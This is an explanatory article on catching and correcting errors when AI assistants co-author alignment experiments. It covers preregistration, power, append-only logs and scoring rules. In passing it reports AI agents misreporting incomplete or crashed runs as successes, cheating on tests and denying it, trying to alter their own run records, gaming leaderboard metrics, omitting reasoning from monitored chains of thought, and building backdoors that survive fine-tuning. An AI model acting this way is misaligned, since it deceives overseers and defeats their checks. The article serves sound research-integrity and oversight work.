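# Error correction when AI assistants co-author alignment experiments

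## What an AI assistant does in an alignment experiment, and what counts as correcting an error

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. Much of the research consists of experiments in which a team changes a language model's training or instructions and measures whether an unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or complying with harmful requests, becomes rarer. AI assistants built on language models now do a good part of this work, including proposing hypotheses, writing code, starting training jobs, analysing the output and drafting the results. They make mistakes at each of these steps, and some end up in the finished report. Error correction is the set of habits and checks a team uses to find these mistakes and correct the record.

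### An experiment on deceptive answers

Suppose a model gives deceptive answers to 30% of a set of test questions after its usual fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of examples). The team proposes adding examples in which the model keeps to a correct answer while a user presses for a wrong one. They expect this to lower the rate to 20%, and they ask an AI assistant to test the hypothesis.

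Somebody first has to define a deceptive answer in a way that separates lies from honest mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model asserts under pressure with what it asserts without it. For each factual claim, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, with two additional indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a pressured answer that contradicts that belief counts as a lie. Evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs go into separate categories.

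An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, does the sorting. Ren and colleagues had the judge identify which version of the claim each answer commits to, then used ordinary code to make the comparison. On 150 examples that they labelled by hand, the automated verdict agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. Disagreement on about one item in seven is a lot when the effect of interest is ten points. Errors that affect both models equally shrink the difference between them, while uneven errors can create a difference or hide one. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, found uneven errors in a similar real experiment, in which they fine-tuned two models to stop affirming users' false beliefs. When they audited answers that their text-matching detector had passed as clean, 25 of 60 from the untreated model were deceptive,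 and none from a treated one. The detector had therefore understated how deceptive the untreated model was, and so how much the fine-tuning helped.

The baseline is the score that a new result has to beat. In the deception experiment, it comes from fine-tuning the same model on the old recipe and asking it the same questions. The assistant must keep those questions out of the training data and out of any tuning it does along the way, or the model may learn to answer them without learning the behaviour. A score on data reserved like this is a held-out metric. A run is one execution of the experiment with a fixed configuration. Each run has a random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Changing only the seed will move the deception rate a little, so a rate of 20% from a single run may be partly luck.

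The number of questions matters too. With 500 questions, the predicted drop is from 150 deceptive answers to 100, and the margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points either way (treating the two models' answers as independent samples). With 100 questions, the margin grows to twelve points, and a standard significance test would miss a real ten-point drop roughly six times in ten, so a null result (no detected drop) would be weak evidence that the new recipe doesn't work.

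### The research loop, and who does what in it

The work goes round a loop of hypothesis, code, run, analysis and write-up, and the write-up usually suggests the next hypothesis.

The assistant first turns a hunch into a detailed plan. A prompt in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), for example, asks a model for the best first experiment on an alignment proposal, with the exact models, data sources, evaluation metrics and order of experiments, in enough detail for someone to implement it "to the letter". The assistant then writes scripts that build the training examples, fine-tune the model, put the questions to it and score the replies. An accidental error in these scripts, such as drawing the new training examples from the held-out questions, could produce the whole ten-point drop. Once the runs start, jobs crash or stop early, and someone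 has to decide which to restart and which to discard. With three seeds for each recipe, the analysis reduces 3,000 scored answers to six rates and one comparison. The write-up states what the team did and what it concludes from the results.

The AI's share of this work varies from stage to stage. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, splits AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). It rates AI's part in more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5. At 2, the AI assists while a human leads the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the scale is useful for describing who did what.

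Tang and Khanna kept their assistant near the lower of those two settings. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, judged answers under written rules and helped with the literature review, utility code such as plotting, and editing the text. The two researchers reviewed and tested the code, and they say the experimental decisions and conclusions are their own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, which were ordinary programming rather than alignment research. People made about 70% of the planning decisions in those sessions but only 20% of the execution decisions. In an experiment, execution includes choices such as how to score a garbled reply or what to do with an unfinished run, so even an assistant that only helps makes decisions that affect the result, and a few of them can move a rate by several points.

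An assistant that works alone for hours or days is called a research agent. It is a language model that carries out research over many steps by running code and using tools. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes research agents by whether the system or a person chooses the next action within a stage of the research. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, starts its jobs and records what it does.

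This way of working is now routine at the largest companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company has an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still involved at least one human intervention. In alignment research, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents search for training fixes for up to 48 hours in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

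People still choose what to research and judge the results. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a safety project in which agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic also lists knowing "which results to trust" among the things people still do better.

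That judgement is hard to make from a finished report. Someone who did not watch the work needs its provenance, a record linking each reported claim to the run, code and data that produced it. Code alone can show how an agent could have got 20%, but not which run produced that figure. Tang and Khanna released a ledger that links each number in their paper to a result file. Such records are not yet standard for research agents. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

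### The norms of error correction

An assistant that answers "good catch" when a researcher points out a bug has not corrected anything yet. The correction is complete when the recorded claim has changed, along with whatever rested on it. Most of the norms that make this possible are older than AI research:

- Say in advance what would count against the hypothesis. Before the first run, the team might write down that an average drop of less than five points over three seeds means the new recipe has failed.
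- Record every run, including the ones that crashed, with its configuration, seed, code version and output.
- Revise when the evidence disagrees. If the first two seeds come back at 29% and 31%, an assistant that still calls the recipe promising is anchoring: keeping an earlier guess when later evidence should have changed it.
- Report null results, and say how large an effect the test could have detected.
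- Disclose selection. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has a small example of how to do it. The researchers fine-tuned a model three times with the same recipe, found that the three versions behaved almost identically, picked one for all their results, and told the reader so. To show one run out of eight and leave out the other seven is selective reporting, even if every printed digit is true.
- Withdraw what fails. If someone finds a bug in the scoring code and the 20% becomes 28%, the original claim needs a retraction, and any later experiment that took 20% as its starting point needs another look.

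These norms still allow exploration. An assistant may find a pattern nobody predicted, such as the new recipe helping only on questions about history, and the pattern may be real. The write-up only has to present it as something found after the fact and not yet tested in a fresh run.

### Right, faithful, well meant

People who complain about unreliable AI research tend to conflate three questions: whether the result is correct, whether the report matches the work, and whether the assistant meant to mislead.

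A result can be wrong even when the report describes the work accurately, and a false report can contain a correct result. Suppose the scoring script drops the longest replies without warning, and the new recipe makes deceptive replies longer. The assistant measures 20%, reports 20% and describes its procedure faithfully, but the result is wrong. Suppose instead that the assistant trains one model and writes that it trained three, and another laboratory later confirms the ten-point drop. The result is right, but the report is still false. This second case is overclaiming, which means reporting more than the recorded work supports, and the later confirmation does not excuse it.

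A social science experiment provides data that separates the two questions. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents repeatedly tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When the researchers planted a prior opinion in the prompt, the agents used different methods, but their overall estimates and final verdicts did not shift. The bias appeared in how the agents narrated the findings, so checking only the numbers would have missed it.

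Intent is much harder to establish. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. It also says they seem to "try" to make their output look good, and the quotation marks around "try" are a reasonable caution. A false "three seeds" might be left over from the original plan because nobody updated it, or it might reflect training that rewarded complete-looking reports. Ren and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They define lying as requiring an intention to mislead, but their benchmark builds that intention into the scenarios and does not check for it separately.

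Researchers can correct most errors without knowing why the assistant made them. They can rerun the experiment to check the result and compare the report with the log to check its accuracy, and the corrected sentence will be the same whatever the cause. Motive matters more when they are deciding how far to trust the rest of the assistant's work. Sabotage is a different problem, because an assistant that sabotaged an experiment would also have reason to tamper with the log.

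### Why alignment research needs these norms

Alignment researchers care most about how a model will behave once it is deployed and the stakes are real, but they can seldom measure this directly, so they use proxies such as the deception rate. That rate could improve for the wrong reason. Under the MASK scoring rules, a model that evaded every question asked under pressure would have a deception rate of zero.

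Tang and Khanna found that one of the training methods they compared cut deception in one model from 66.6% to 0.7% without harming its scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. But the method had also taught the model to ignore its context. Before training, the model kept 27 of the 30 secrets it was told to keep; afterwards it kept 2. Its adherence to harmless instructions in the system prompt (the operator's standing orders to the model) fell from 94.2% to 74.8%. The method they then proposed avoided most of this damage, but only because they had run extra tests to look for it. A report that gave only the deception rate and the two standard test scores would have been accurate but misleading.

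In many fields, later experiments or the world eventually expose a mistake like that. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that alignment can count on this. Their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argues that automated alignment research could mislead even if no agent is scheming. An over-optimistic safety assessment may lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone catches the error. Whoever makes that decision is unlikely to read the logs of the deception experiment. They may see a single line, "deception down by a third", which looks the same whether the figure is the average of three planned runs or the best of eight.

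## Before the run: fixing the hypothesis, the test and the log

An assistant could test the hypothesis in the deception experiment in dozens of ways. It could count evasive answers as honest or leave them out, keep garbled replies or drop them, and compare the new model with a model trained with the old recipe or with the model before any fine-tuning. Each choice is defensible, but an assistant that chooses after seeing the scores can end up with a ten-point drop that other reasonable choices would not have produced, even if no one meant to cheat.

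Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how far such choices can move a result. The experiment tested whether an arbitrary number in a prompt pulls a language model's estimate towards it, as happens with people. Its 2,430 versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the questions, the treatment of outliers and other choices. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across them, so a researcher who reported only one version could have reached almost any conclusion about the effect. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, so little stops anyone from trying many. Fine-tuning a model costs more, but rescoring 3,000 saved answers under a new rule is nearly free.

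Psychologists had the same trouble with human subjects. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Psychologists' main remedy was preregistration, which means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, which is consistent with preregistration reducing bias, although teams that preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

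### Writing the hypothesis down

Research agents seldom work like this. Ding and colleagues say that current systems most often omit power analysis (working out how much data a test needs), preregistration of the main comparison and disclosure of every test attempted. They also describe an agent that changes a method, a dataset and a training setting at once and credits the improvement to its own idea. The deception experiment could easily go wrong in the same way. The new recipe adds examples, so the new model also trains for longer, which might account for the drop. To rule that out, the old recipe needs an equal number of neutral examples.

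A plan that an assistant cannot quietly reinterpret might look like this:

| Item | Entry in the plan | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The new recipe lowers the deception rate from about 30% to 20%, compared with the old recipe plus an equal number of neutral examples | Crediting the recipe with the effect of longer training |
| Measure | Deceptive answers divided by all questions asked, using one named judge model and prompt; separate counts of evasive and garbled answers | Counting evasion as honesty, or switching judges |
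| Sample | 500 held-out questions; seeds 1, 2 and 3 for each recipe | Stopping when the numbers look good |
| Exclusions and retries | Hardware and network failures only; one retry with the same seed; garbled replies stay in the total | Dropping awkward answers or runs |
| Result that counts against it | An average drop of less than five points, or a rise of more than five points in evasive and garbled answers | Calling a two-point drop "promising" |
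| Exploratory analyses | Any breakdown by topic | Presenting a lucky subgroup as the prediction |

Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents also has researchers report the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and a history of the pilot work. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is often legitimate, but readers should know about it, because the researcher may have kept the prompt that gave the expected pattern.

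Rules for when to stop retrying are easy to forget until something breaks. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one part of the experiment kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers committed to treating another failure as missing data, and they did so when it failed. They recorded the decision in their log of departures from the plan, though a rule written before the first attempt would have been better still. They planned their success criteria more carefully, committing to call a hypothesis supported only if the test gave p < 0.05 in the predicted direction and to give a null result the same prominence as a positive one.

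### How many questions

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. For a fall from 30% to 20%, the number of questions needed in each arm (each of the two recipes) is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

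The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two rates. The formula divides by the square of the expected drop, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many questions.

| Questions per arm | Power for a fall from 30% to 20% | Power for a fall from 30% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 8% |
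| 100 | 38% | 12% |
| 290 | 80% | 27% |
| 500 | 96% | 43% |
| 1,250 | over 99% | 80% |

If an assistant picks 50 prompts per arm because they run quickly, the experiment has about a one in five chance of detecting the predicted drop. A difference would also have to reach about 17 points to be significant, so any significant result would greatly exaggerate a true drop of ten points.

The reliability of the plan's five-point cutoff also depends on the sample size. With 500 questions, sampling error alone would cause a recipe with no benefit to pass the cutoff about 4% of the time, and a recipe with a true ten-point benefit to miss it about 3% of the time. With 50 questions, each error would happen more than a quarter of the time.

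These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge erred as often as the MASK verdicts disagreed with human labels (13.6% of the time), and equally in both directions, a true ten-point drop would show up as about seven points. The team would then need about 640 questions per arm, and its 500 questions per arm would give about 70% power rather than 96%.

Pairing can recover some of that, because both models answer the same questions. Suppose that on 15 of every 100 questions the new recipe changes a deceptive answer to a non-deceptive one, and on 5 it does the reverse. A paired test, which looks only at the questions where the two models differ, would need about 155 questions to reach 80% power with a perfect judge. The plan has to name the test, because an assistant that tries both the paired and unpaired tests and reports the better result has added another hidden choice.

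Adding more questions doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs. Suppose a model's true deception rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If the team trained each recipe once and ran the standard test on 290 questions, it would declare a difference between two equally good recipes nearly one time in five. The team therefore trains each recipe with three seeds and uses an analysis that accounts for the variation between them. Pooling all the answers as if they came from one model would hide that variation.

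### Trying to break the claim

A fixed plan stops an assistant from changing the test later, but the test may have been easy to pass from the start. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes a stricter standard called falsification-first. Under this standard, the agent's main task is to look for ways the claim could fail, and a result is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it.

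Fa and Culjak start from a difference between programming and data analysis. A coding agent can test each version of a program, and each failure eliminates a wrong version. An agent that keeps reanalysing one dataset mostly adds to the list of explanations that fit. Only new measurements designed to tell those explanations apart can shorten the list. Fa and Culjak add that an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can try to refute it just as easily, so failing to try is harder to excuse than it used to be.

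To show how easily the analyses multiply, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They asked one for evidence that higher vitamin D goes with less depression and the other for evidence of no correlation, and told both to make only defensible choices. The first agent found that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found practically no association (p = 0.855).

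The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent found a less precise analysis, which is only weak evidence that there is no link. Both agents were following orders, so the demonstration is little evidence of how often agents do this unprompted. In the immigration experiment described earlier, planting an opinion in the prompt did not shift the coding agents' overall estimates. Still, the vitamin D example is good reason not to tell an assistant which answer the team hopes for.

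In the deception experiment, some attempts at refutation need no new training. The assistant can rescore the saved answers with a second judge, read a sample by hand and check whether evasions replaced the lies. It can also test whether the model still keeps secrets, which is where Tang and Khanna found the hidden damage in their experiment. Other attempts need new training runs, such as one with examples that resemble the new ones but don't involve pressure. The near-zero cost that Fa and Culjak describe applies only to the attempts that need no new training.

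The standard also slows exploratory work. To confirm an unexpected pattern, such as a benefit only on history questions, the team has to write new questions, perhaps 290 if the expected drop is again from 30% to 20%. Too many checks can also lead a team to reject a sound claim. If each of five independent checks has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, an assistant told to abandon any hypothesis that fails a check would discard 23% of its correct ones.

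A sensible compromise is to let the assistant explore freely but hold its conclusions to a stricter standard. Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's unconfirmed output as a hypothesis, and Vaccaro would label each analysis in advance as confirmatory or exploratory. The assistant can then look for patterns anywhere, provided it logs the search and reserves a separate set of questions for the final test. Before running any checks, the team should list the ones a claim must pass and state what it will do if the claim fails one.

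### Locking the plan

If the plan is an ordinary text file, an agent with access to the project folder may change it while updating other files. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. *CONFIRM* (2026), a system for brain-imaging research, has the agent turn a question into a machine-readable plan. The software hashes and locks the plan before anything reads the outcome data, and fixed scripts then fit the statistical models. Once the plan is locked, the agent cannot change the outcome variable or the criteria for replication.

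Researchers should lock the plan after the pilot, because that is when they find most bad rules. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a machine learning study in which Claude helped plan the analyses and write the code, followed that order. During the pilot, one rule for choosing video clips turned out to be statistically wrong, so the researcher removed it, reran the pilot and then locked the plan. The code for the main study would not run if the plan's hash had changed, and the main study used none of the pilot's scenes.

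The researcher called these plans "locked in advance" and avoided the word "preregistration" because they had never gone to a public registry. A local lock protects a team from drifting from its plan, but outsiders can't rely on it, because anyone who controls the files can rebuild the lock later with an earlier date. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), the researchers sent the hash of their whole package to an external timestamping service, which anchored it in the Bitcoin blockchain. The timestamp proves that the package existed by a certain time without revealing its contents.

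It is easy to leave important files out of the lock. For *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, the software checked 167 files before the formal run could start, but the researchers had left the preregistration documents off the list. They recorded the hashes of those documents afterwards, from a version they had published before the run, and disclosed the omission.

Researchers also need a way to amend their plans. Each amendment should include a reason and a timestamp, and should be made before anyone sees the data it affects. *The Agent Knew* (2026), an AI safety study, lists in a table when each plan was locked and any deviations from it. One plan has eight amendments, and ten plans were locked on a single day. At that pace, a team could lock many plans and publish only the ones that worked, so a timestamp is much more useful when readers can see the full list.

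### What the harness should record

The plan fixes what ought to happen, and the log shows what did. For each run, a usable log needs at least these fields:

| Field | Example | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis identifier | H1, with the hash of the locked plan | Which prediction the run was testing |
| Commit hash | 4f7a1d0 | The exact version of the code |
| Configuration | new_recipe.yaml, with its hash | Training settings, prompts, model and judge versions |
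| Seed | 2 | Whether the run was one of those planned |
| Data version | Hashes of the training and test files | Whether the data changed between runs |
| Environment | Container digest | The installed software |
| Start and end | 3 November, 09:14 to 13:52 UTC | The order of the runs, and any that stopped early |
| Exit status | Completed, crashed, timed out or stopped by a person | Whether the output is complete |
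| Raw output path | runs/0142/answers.jsonl, with its hash | The answers behind the score |
| Human interventions | 11:20, researcher raised the memory limit and resumed the job | What the agent did not do alone |

A container is a packaged copy of the software a program runs in, and its digest is a hash of the contents. A label such as "latest" doesn't reliably identify the software, because somebody can later attach it to different software. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two scores about ten points apart, supposedly for the same model on the same programming benchmark, and could not decide which to cite after an afternoon with the reports and the code. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they then rated how fully twelve papers described their evaluations. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and none gave a container digest.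 A single auditor scored the papers in one pass, so 0.38 is a rough figure, but the missing digests are easy to verify.

The harness should write this log because an agent whose process has crashed cannot record the crash. If the harness opens an entry before it starts the job, a killed run leaves an entry with no end time. An agent's own account can also repeat its mistakes, since an agent that wrongly believes it trained three models will log three. *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, warns that agents given a plan with many parts may add experiments nobody asked for, change the success criteria or declare success on incomplete results. Its harness therefore gives the agent one item at a time.

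Asking the agent afterwards what it did is a poor substitute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Those were not research tasks, but a log that depends on the agent's honesty has the same weakness. The agent can still add notes in a field that identifies them as its own. People also have to add some entries, because the harness does not record edits that a researcher makes to files directly on the server.

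The log should also be append-only, so that anyone correcting an entry has to add a new one that refers to the old. If a scoring bug turns 20% into 28%, both figures stay in the log, along with the time and reason for the change. Otherwise an agent tidying up after a failed job may delete the only evidence that the job ever ran. Such edits are easy to detect if each entry includes the hash of the one before, because changing an old entry then breaks the chain of hashes. The agent should not have permission to write to the log directly. OpenAI has reported agents trying to alter their own run records, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026).

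### The rule that turns a record into a score

Even with a complete log, the score depends on how garbled replies are counted. Suppose the new recipe gives 100 deceptive answers and 60 garbled ones out of 500, while the old recipe gives 150 deceptive answers and none garbled. If garbled replies count as not deceptive, the deception rate falls from 30% to 20%. If the scoring script drops them, it falls to about 23%, and if they count as deceptive, it rises to 32%. Under the plan above, garbled replies count as not deceptive, but a recipe fails if evasive and garbled answers rise by more than five points, so this one would fail.

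*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes a publication format designed around this problem. A rollout is the record of one episode of an agent's work. The card preserves the task, the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results returned, the files produced, the timing and any failures. It also lists each reporting rule, the procedure that turned the records into a score. Each rule has a "drops manifest" that lists what the rule read, filtered out or merged. If a team cannot release everything, the card lists what is missing and why.

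Masters and colleagues then applied different scoring rules to the same saved work. MLE-Bench tests agents on past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. One archive of submissions scored 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor, but 13.3% when only gold medals counted. On τ-bench, a test of tool use, switching the grader moved scores by 16.9 points and reversed the order of two leading models. Scores on two simpler tests, a coding test and a science quiz, shifted by only 0.6 and 1.0 points. Agents' work leaves more to interpret, such as partial successes and runs that never produced an answer.

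Current practice is weakest in its handling of missing answers. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped at least some failures without showing a count. A team that builds its experiment on one of these tools adopts the tool's rule for handling failures, probably without knowing the rule exists.

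Researchers can also use saved records to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. An earlier benchmark had recorded whether agents refused harmful requests and, separately, which tools they used. Masters and colleagues looked at 4,855 responses whose text was safe and found that in 1,002 of them the agent had made a forbidden tool call, nearly always while visibly refusing the request. A score based on the text alone would have passed them all. As its designers acknowledge, the format doesn't prevent a team from publishing only the cards for its favourite runs.

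### What the model's written reasoning can and cannot show

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and a harness can save that too. It may show why an assistant made a choice that the other fields only record. For example, a line about skipping the longest replies because they slow down the judge would lead a reviewer to the bug. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

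An AI assistant's written reasoning may leave out some of its decisions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. One of them is models' need to write out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Deciding what to do with a garbled reply is far easier than solving those problems, so an assistant may do it without writing anything down.

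AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

The trend seems likely to continue. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some of these properties are weakening faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, to stronger reasoning without written steps. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies but expects more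 intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Even if every model wrote down everything it considered, the record would omit careless mistakes the model had not noticed. For example, an assistant that accidentally draws its training examples from the held-out questions will not mention the overlap. A reviewer can find the overlap by comparing the two data files listed in the log.

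## During the run: departures from the plan and score chasing

Things can still go wrong overnight with a locked plan and a complete log. Suppose the judge model named in the plan stops responding after the assistant has scored the old recipe but not the new one. The assistant can stop and report the problem, or switch to another judge. If it switches without saying so, the team will find the expected table of six rates in the morning, but some or all of the ten-point drop may come from the change of judge. An assistant could do similar damage by shortening the training to meet a deadline, or by leaving the neutral examples out of the old recipe because they look redundant. In each case the code runs and the job exits normally, but the result no longer tests the hypothesis.

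### Code that runs but tests something else

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, call such departures methodological hallucinations. They mean silent violations of constraints fixed in advance, which leave the code running but undermine the logic of the experiment. They had agents reproduce 30 well-known results from 12 areas of machine learning, so this is evidence from general research rather than alignment. The code ran in 93% of cases, but only 13 of the 30 runs were free of problems. In the other 17, Yu and colleagues counted 33 problems of five kinds:

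| Kind of problem | Runs affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early while claiming a full test | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations of an image generator |
| Changing the protocol without saying so | 6 | A pretrained summarisation model failed to download, so the agent trained one from scratch |
| Losing or replacing the method itself | 5 | The agent tested a language model on tasks of its own choosing instead of the paper's |
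| Reversing the conclusion by working at too small a scale | 4 | On a small dataset, an image model lost to the older networks it was supposed to beat |
| Recording results under the wrong name | 2 | The results file said "acc" where the checking software expected "accuracy" |

The most misleading case involved PPO, a trial-and-error training method. All nine runs on simulated robot-control tasks crashed. The agent still reported success on that kind of task, based on results from a much simpler pole-balancing task.

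These problems are not equally serious. A misnamed metric is a clerical error, while a small experiment can reverse a conclusion even when the code is faithful. Eleven of the 30 runs went wrong if only a changed protocol or a lost method counts. The sorting is also rough. Yu and colleagues describe one run's failure both as a generator that would not compile and as a generator that answered from memory. Many runs probably stopped early because the agents had too little computing power. The plan for one task allowed a single laptop graphics card and 18 hours. Running short of compute is routine in research, and an agent that reports the shortage has done nothing wrong.

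When a job runs out of memory, the agent can process the training examples in smaller groups and add up the results before each update, which changes the outcome very little. Shrinking the images from 256 to 64 pixels a side also saves memory, but it changes what the model has to learn. In the deception experiment, the agent could use smaller groups but should not cut off long replies, because deceptive replies may be longer than honest ones.

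Yu and colleagues find departures by comparing the finished work with a structured plan that lists the claims, datasets, baselines, metrics and required components. A numerical check covers the results file, a language model compares the report with the paper's claims, and a third check searches the structure of the code for the required components. The quality score averaged 44.2 with everything in place. Removing the language-model review lowered it by 5.5 points, removing the code check by 1.6, and removing the numerical check by 0.7.

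That ranking fits the idea that plausible numbers are poor evidence of a faithful run. But Yu and colleagues removed each layer by deleting parts of the agent's instructions, so the figures measure how much those instructions helped the agent. They are weak evidence of how many departures each check would catch.

### Failures that build up over a long campaign

An agent that has a few chances to go wrong in a single run has hundreds in a campaign of many weeks. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments that agents ran on two book-recommendation systems at Amazon. The agents changed the training code or settings, ran the modified version and kept the changes that raised the score. An experiment took under an hour on the smaller system and 9 to 19 hours on the larger one, where it cost about 760 times as much.

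Chandran and colleagues identify five failure modes. The simplest, broken infrastructure, spoiled 18% of the experiments on the larger system. In the worst run on the smaller system, the scoring program timed out on 11 of 30 experiments, and the agent lost 11 in a row before a person stepped in.

Agents also retried approaches that had already failed. On the smaller system, the agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although it had instructions not to try this again because it caused overfitting. Each time, it gave a reason why the circumstances were different. Keeping a written record of negative results made such repeats rarer but didn't end them.

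The third and fourth problems waste effort. An agent would keep adjusting a design it had exhausted. In one case it ran five experiments in a row whose scores were all within about 0.008 of each other, which was within the noise. It also chose experiments without regard to how long they would take, and proposed a 15-hour job as readily as a 30-minute one. About 65% of the experiments on the smaller system were productive.

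Chandran and colleagues call the fifth problem metric fixation. The main score on the smaller system measured how similar the books in a cluster were. The agent found it could raise this score by creating more and more clusters, until many of the deeper ones contained a single book and the hierarchy was useless for browsing. The researchers limited the agent's ability to add clusters and introduced measures of usability, but none of 15 runs met all three usability criteria. They suspect that the criteria conflict, in which case tuning could not have satisfied all three.

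In an example from Chandran and colleagues, the agent raised the score in a way that made the product worse, without changing the scoring program. This suggests that the agent could game the metric, although they say it could not because it was unable to change the evaluator's code.

### Three alignment runs at Arcadia Impact

Score chasing means raising a score in ways that don't advance the question the score stands for, and it happens in alignment research too. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team uses groups of Claude agents for research, describes three runs in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study!* In a typical run, four to six agents receive a task and a description of the metric. They work for about 16 hours and make a couple of hundred submissions, each containing a hypothesis and a result. The software scores every submission on held-out data and posts the score on a leaderboard,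 and the agents can read one another's work. Agents that see this score after every attempt can tune their submissions to the held-out data, so by the end the data is no longer usefully held out.

The first task was to teach a model bundles of invented concepts. A bundle might link the colour red, dogs and triangles, and a model that had learned it could fill in the rest when given some of the items. Scores rose steadily. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and submitted valuable work.

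A closer look turned up three exceptions. One agent had stopped its own run to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public metric as uninformative and was optimising against the held-out one. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise, and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings. This could help it win because the leaderboard counted each agent's best score, and the best of ten equally good submissions usually scores higher than a typical one. The agent said that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

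Arcadia Impact regards these as minor cheating that did not lower the overall quality of the run. It is more worried that the researcher missed them. It suspects that people who already have an impression of a run ask their AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

The second task was to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that further fine-tuning would not remove. The test was too easy, and the agents reached the top score almost at once. Since they could not improve their leaderboard score any further, they devised harder tests, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make backdoors survive random fine-tuning. Arcadia Impact calls this by far its most successful run. When it repeated the run with one fewer agent, the agents again noticed that the metric was useless and built stronger attacks.

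Arcadia Impact's explanation is that agents with no score to raise were free to pursue the purpose of the task. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same task with a score that could still rise, so the task itself may have made the difference. As the agents succeeded, their descriptions of their work became harder and harder to follow, though the researchers still had to verify the result. An agent wrote that one late submission "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution".

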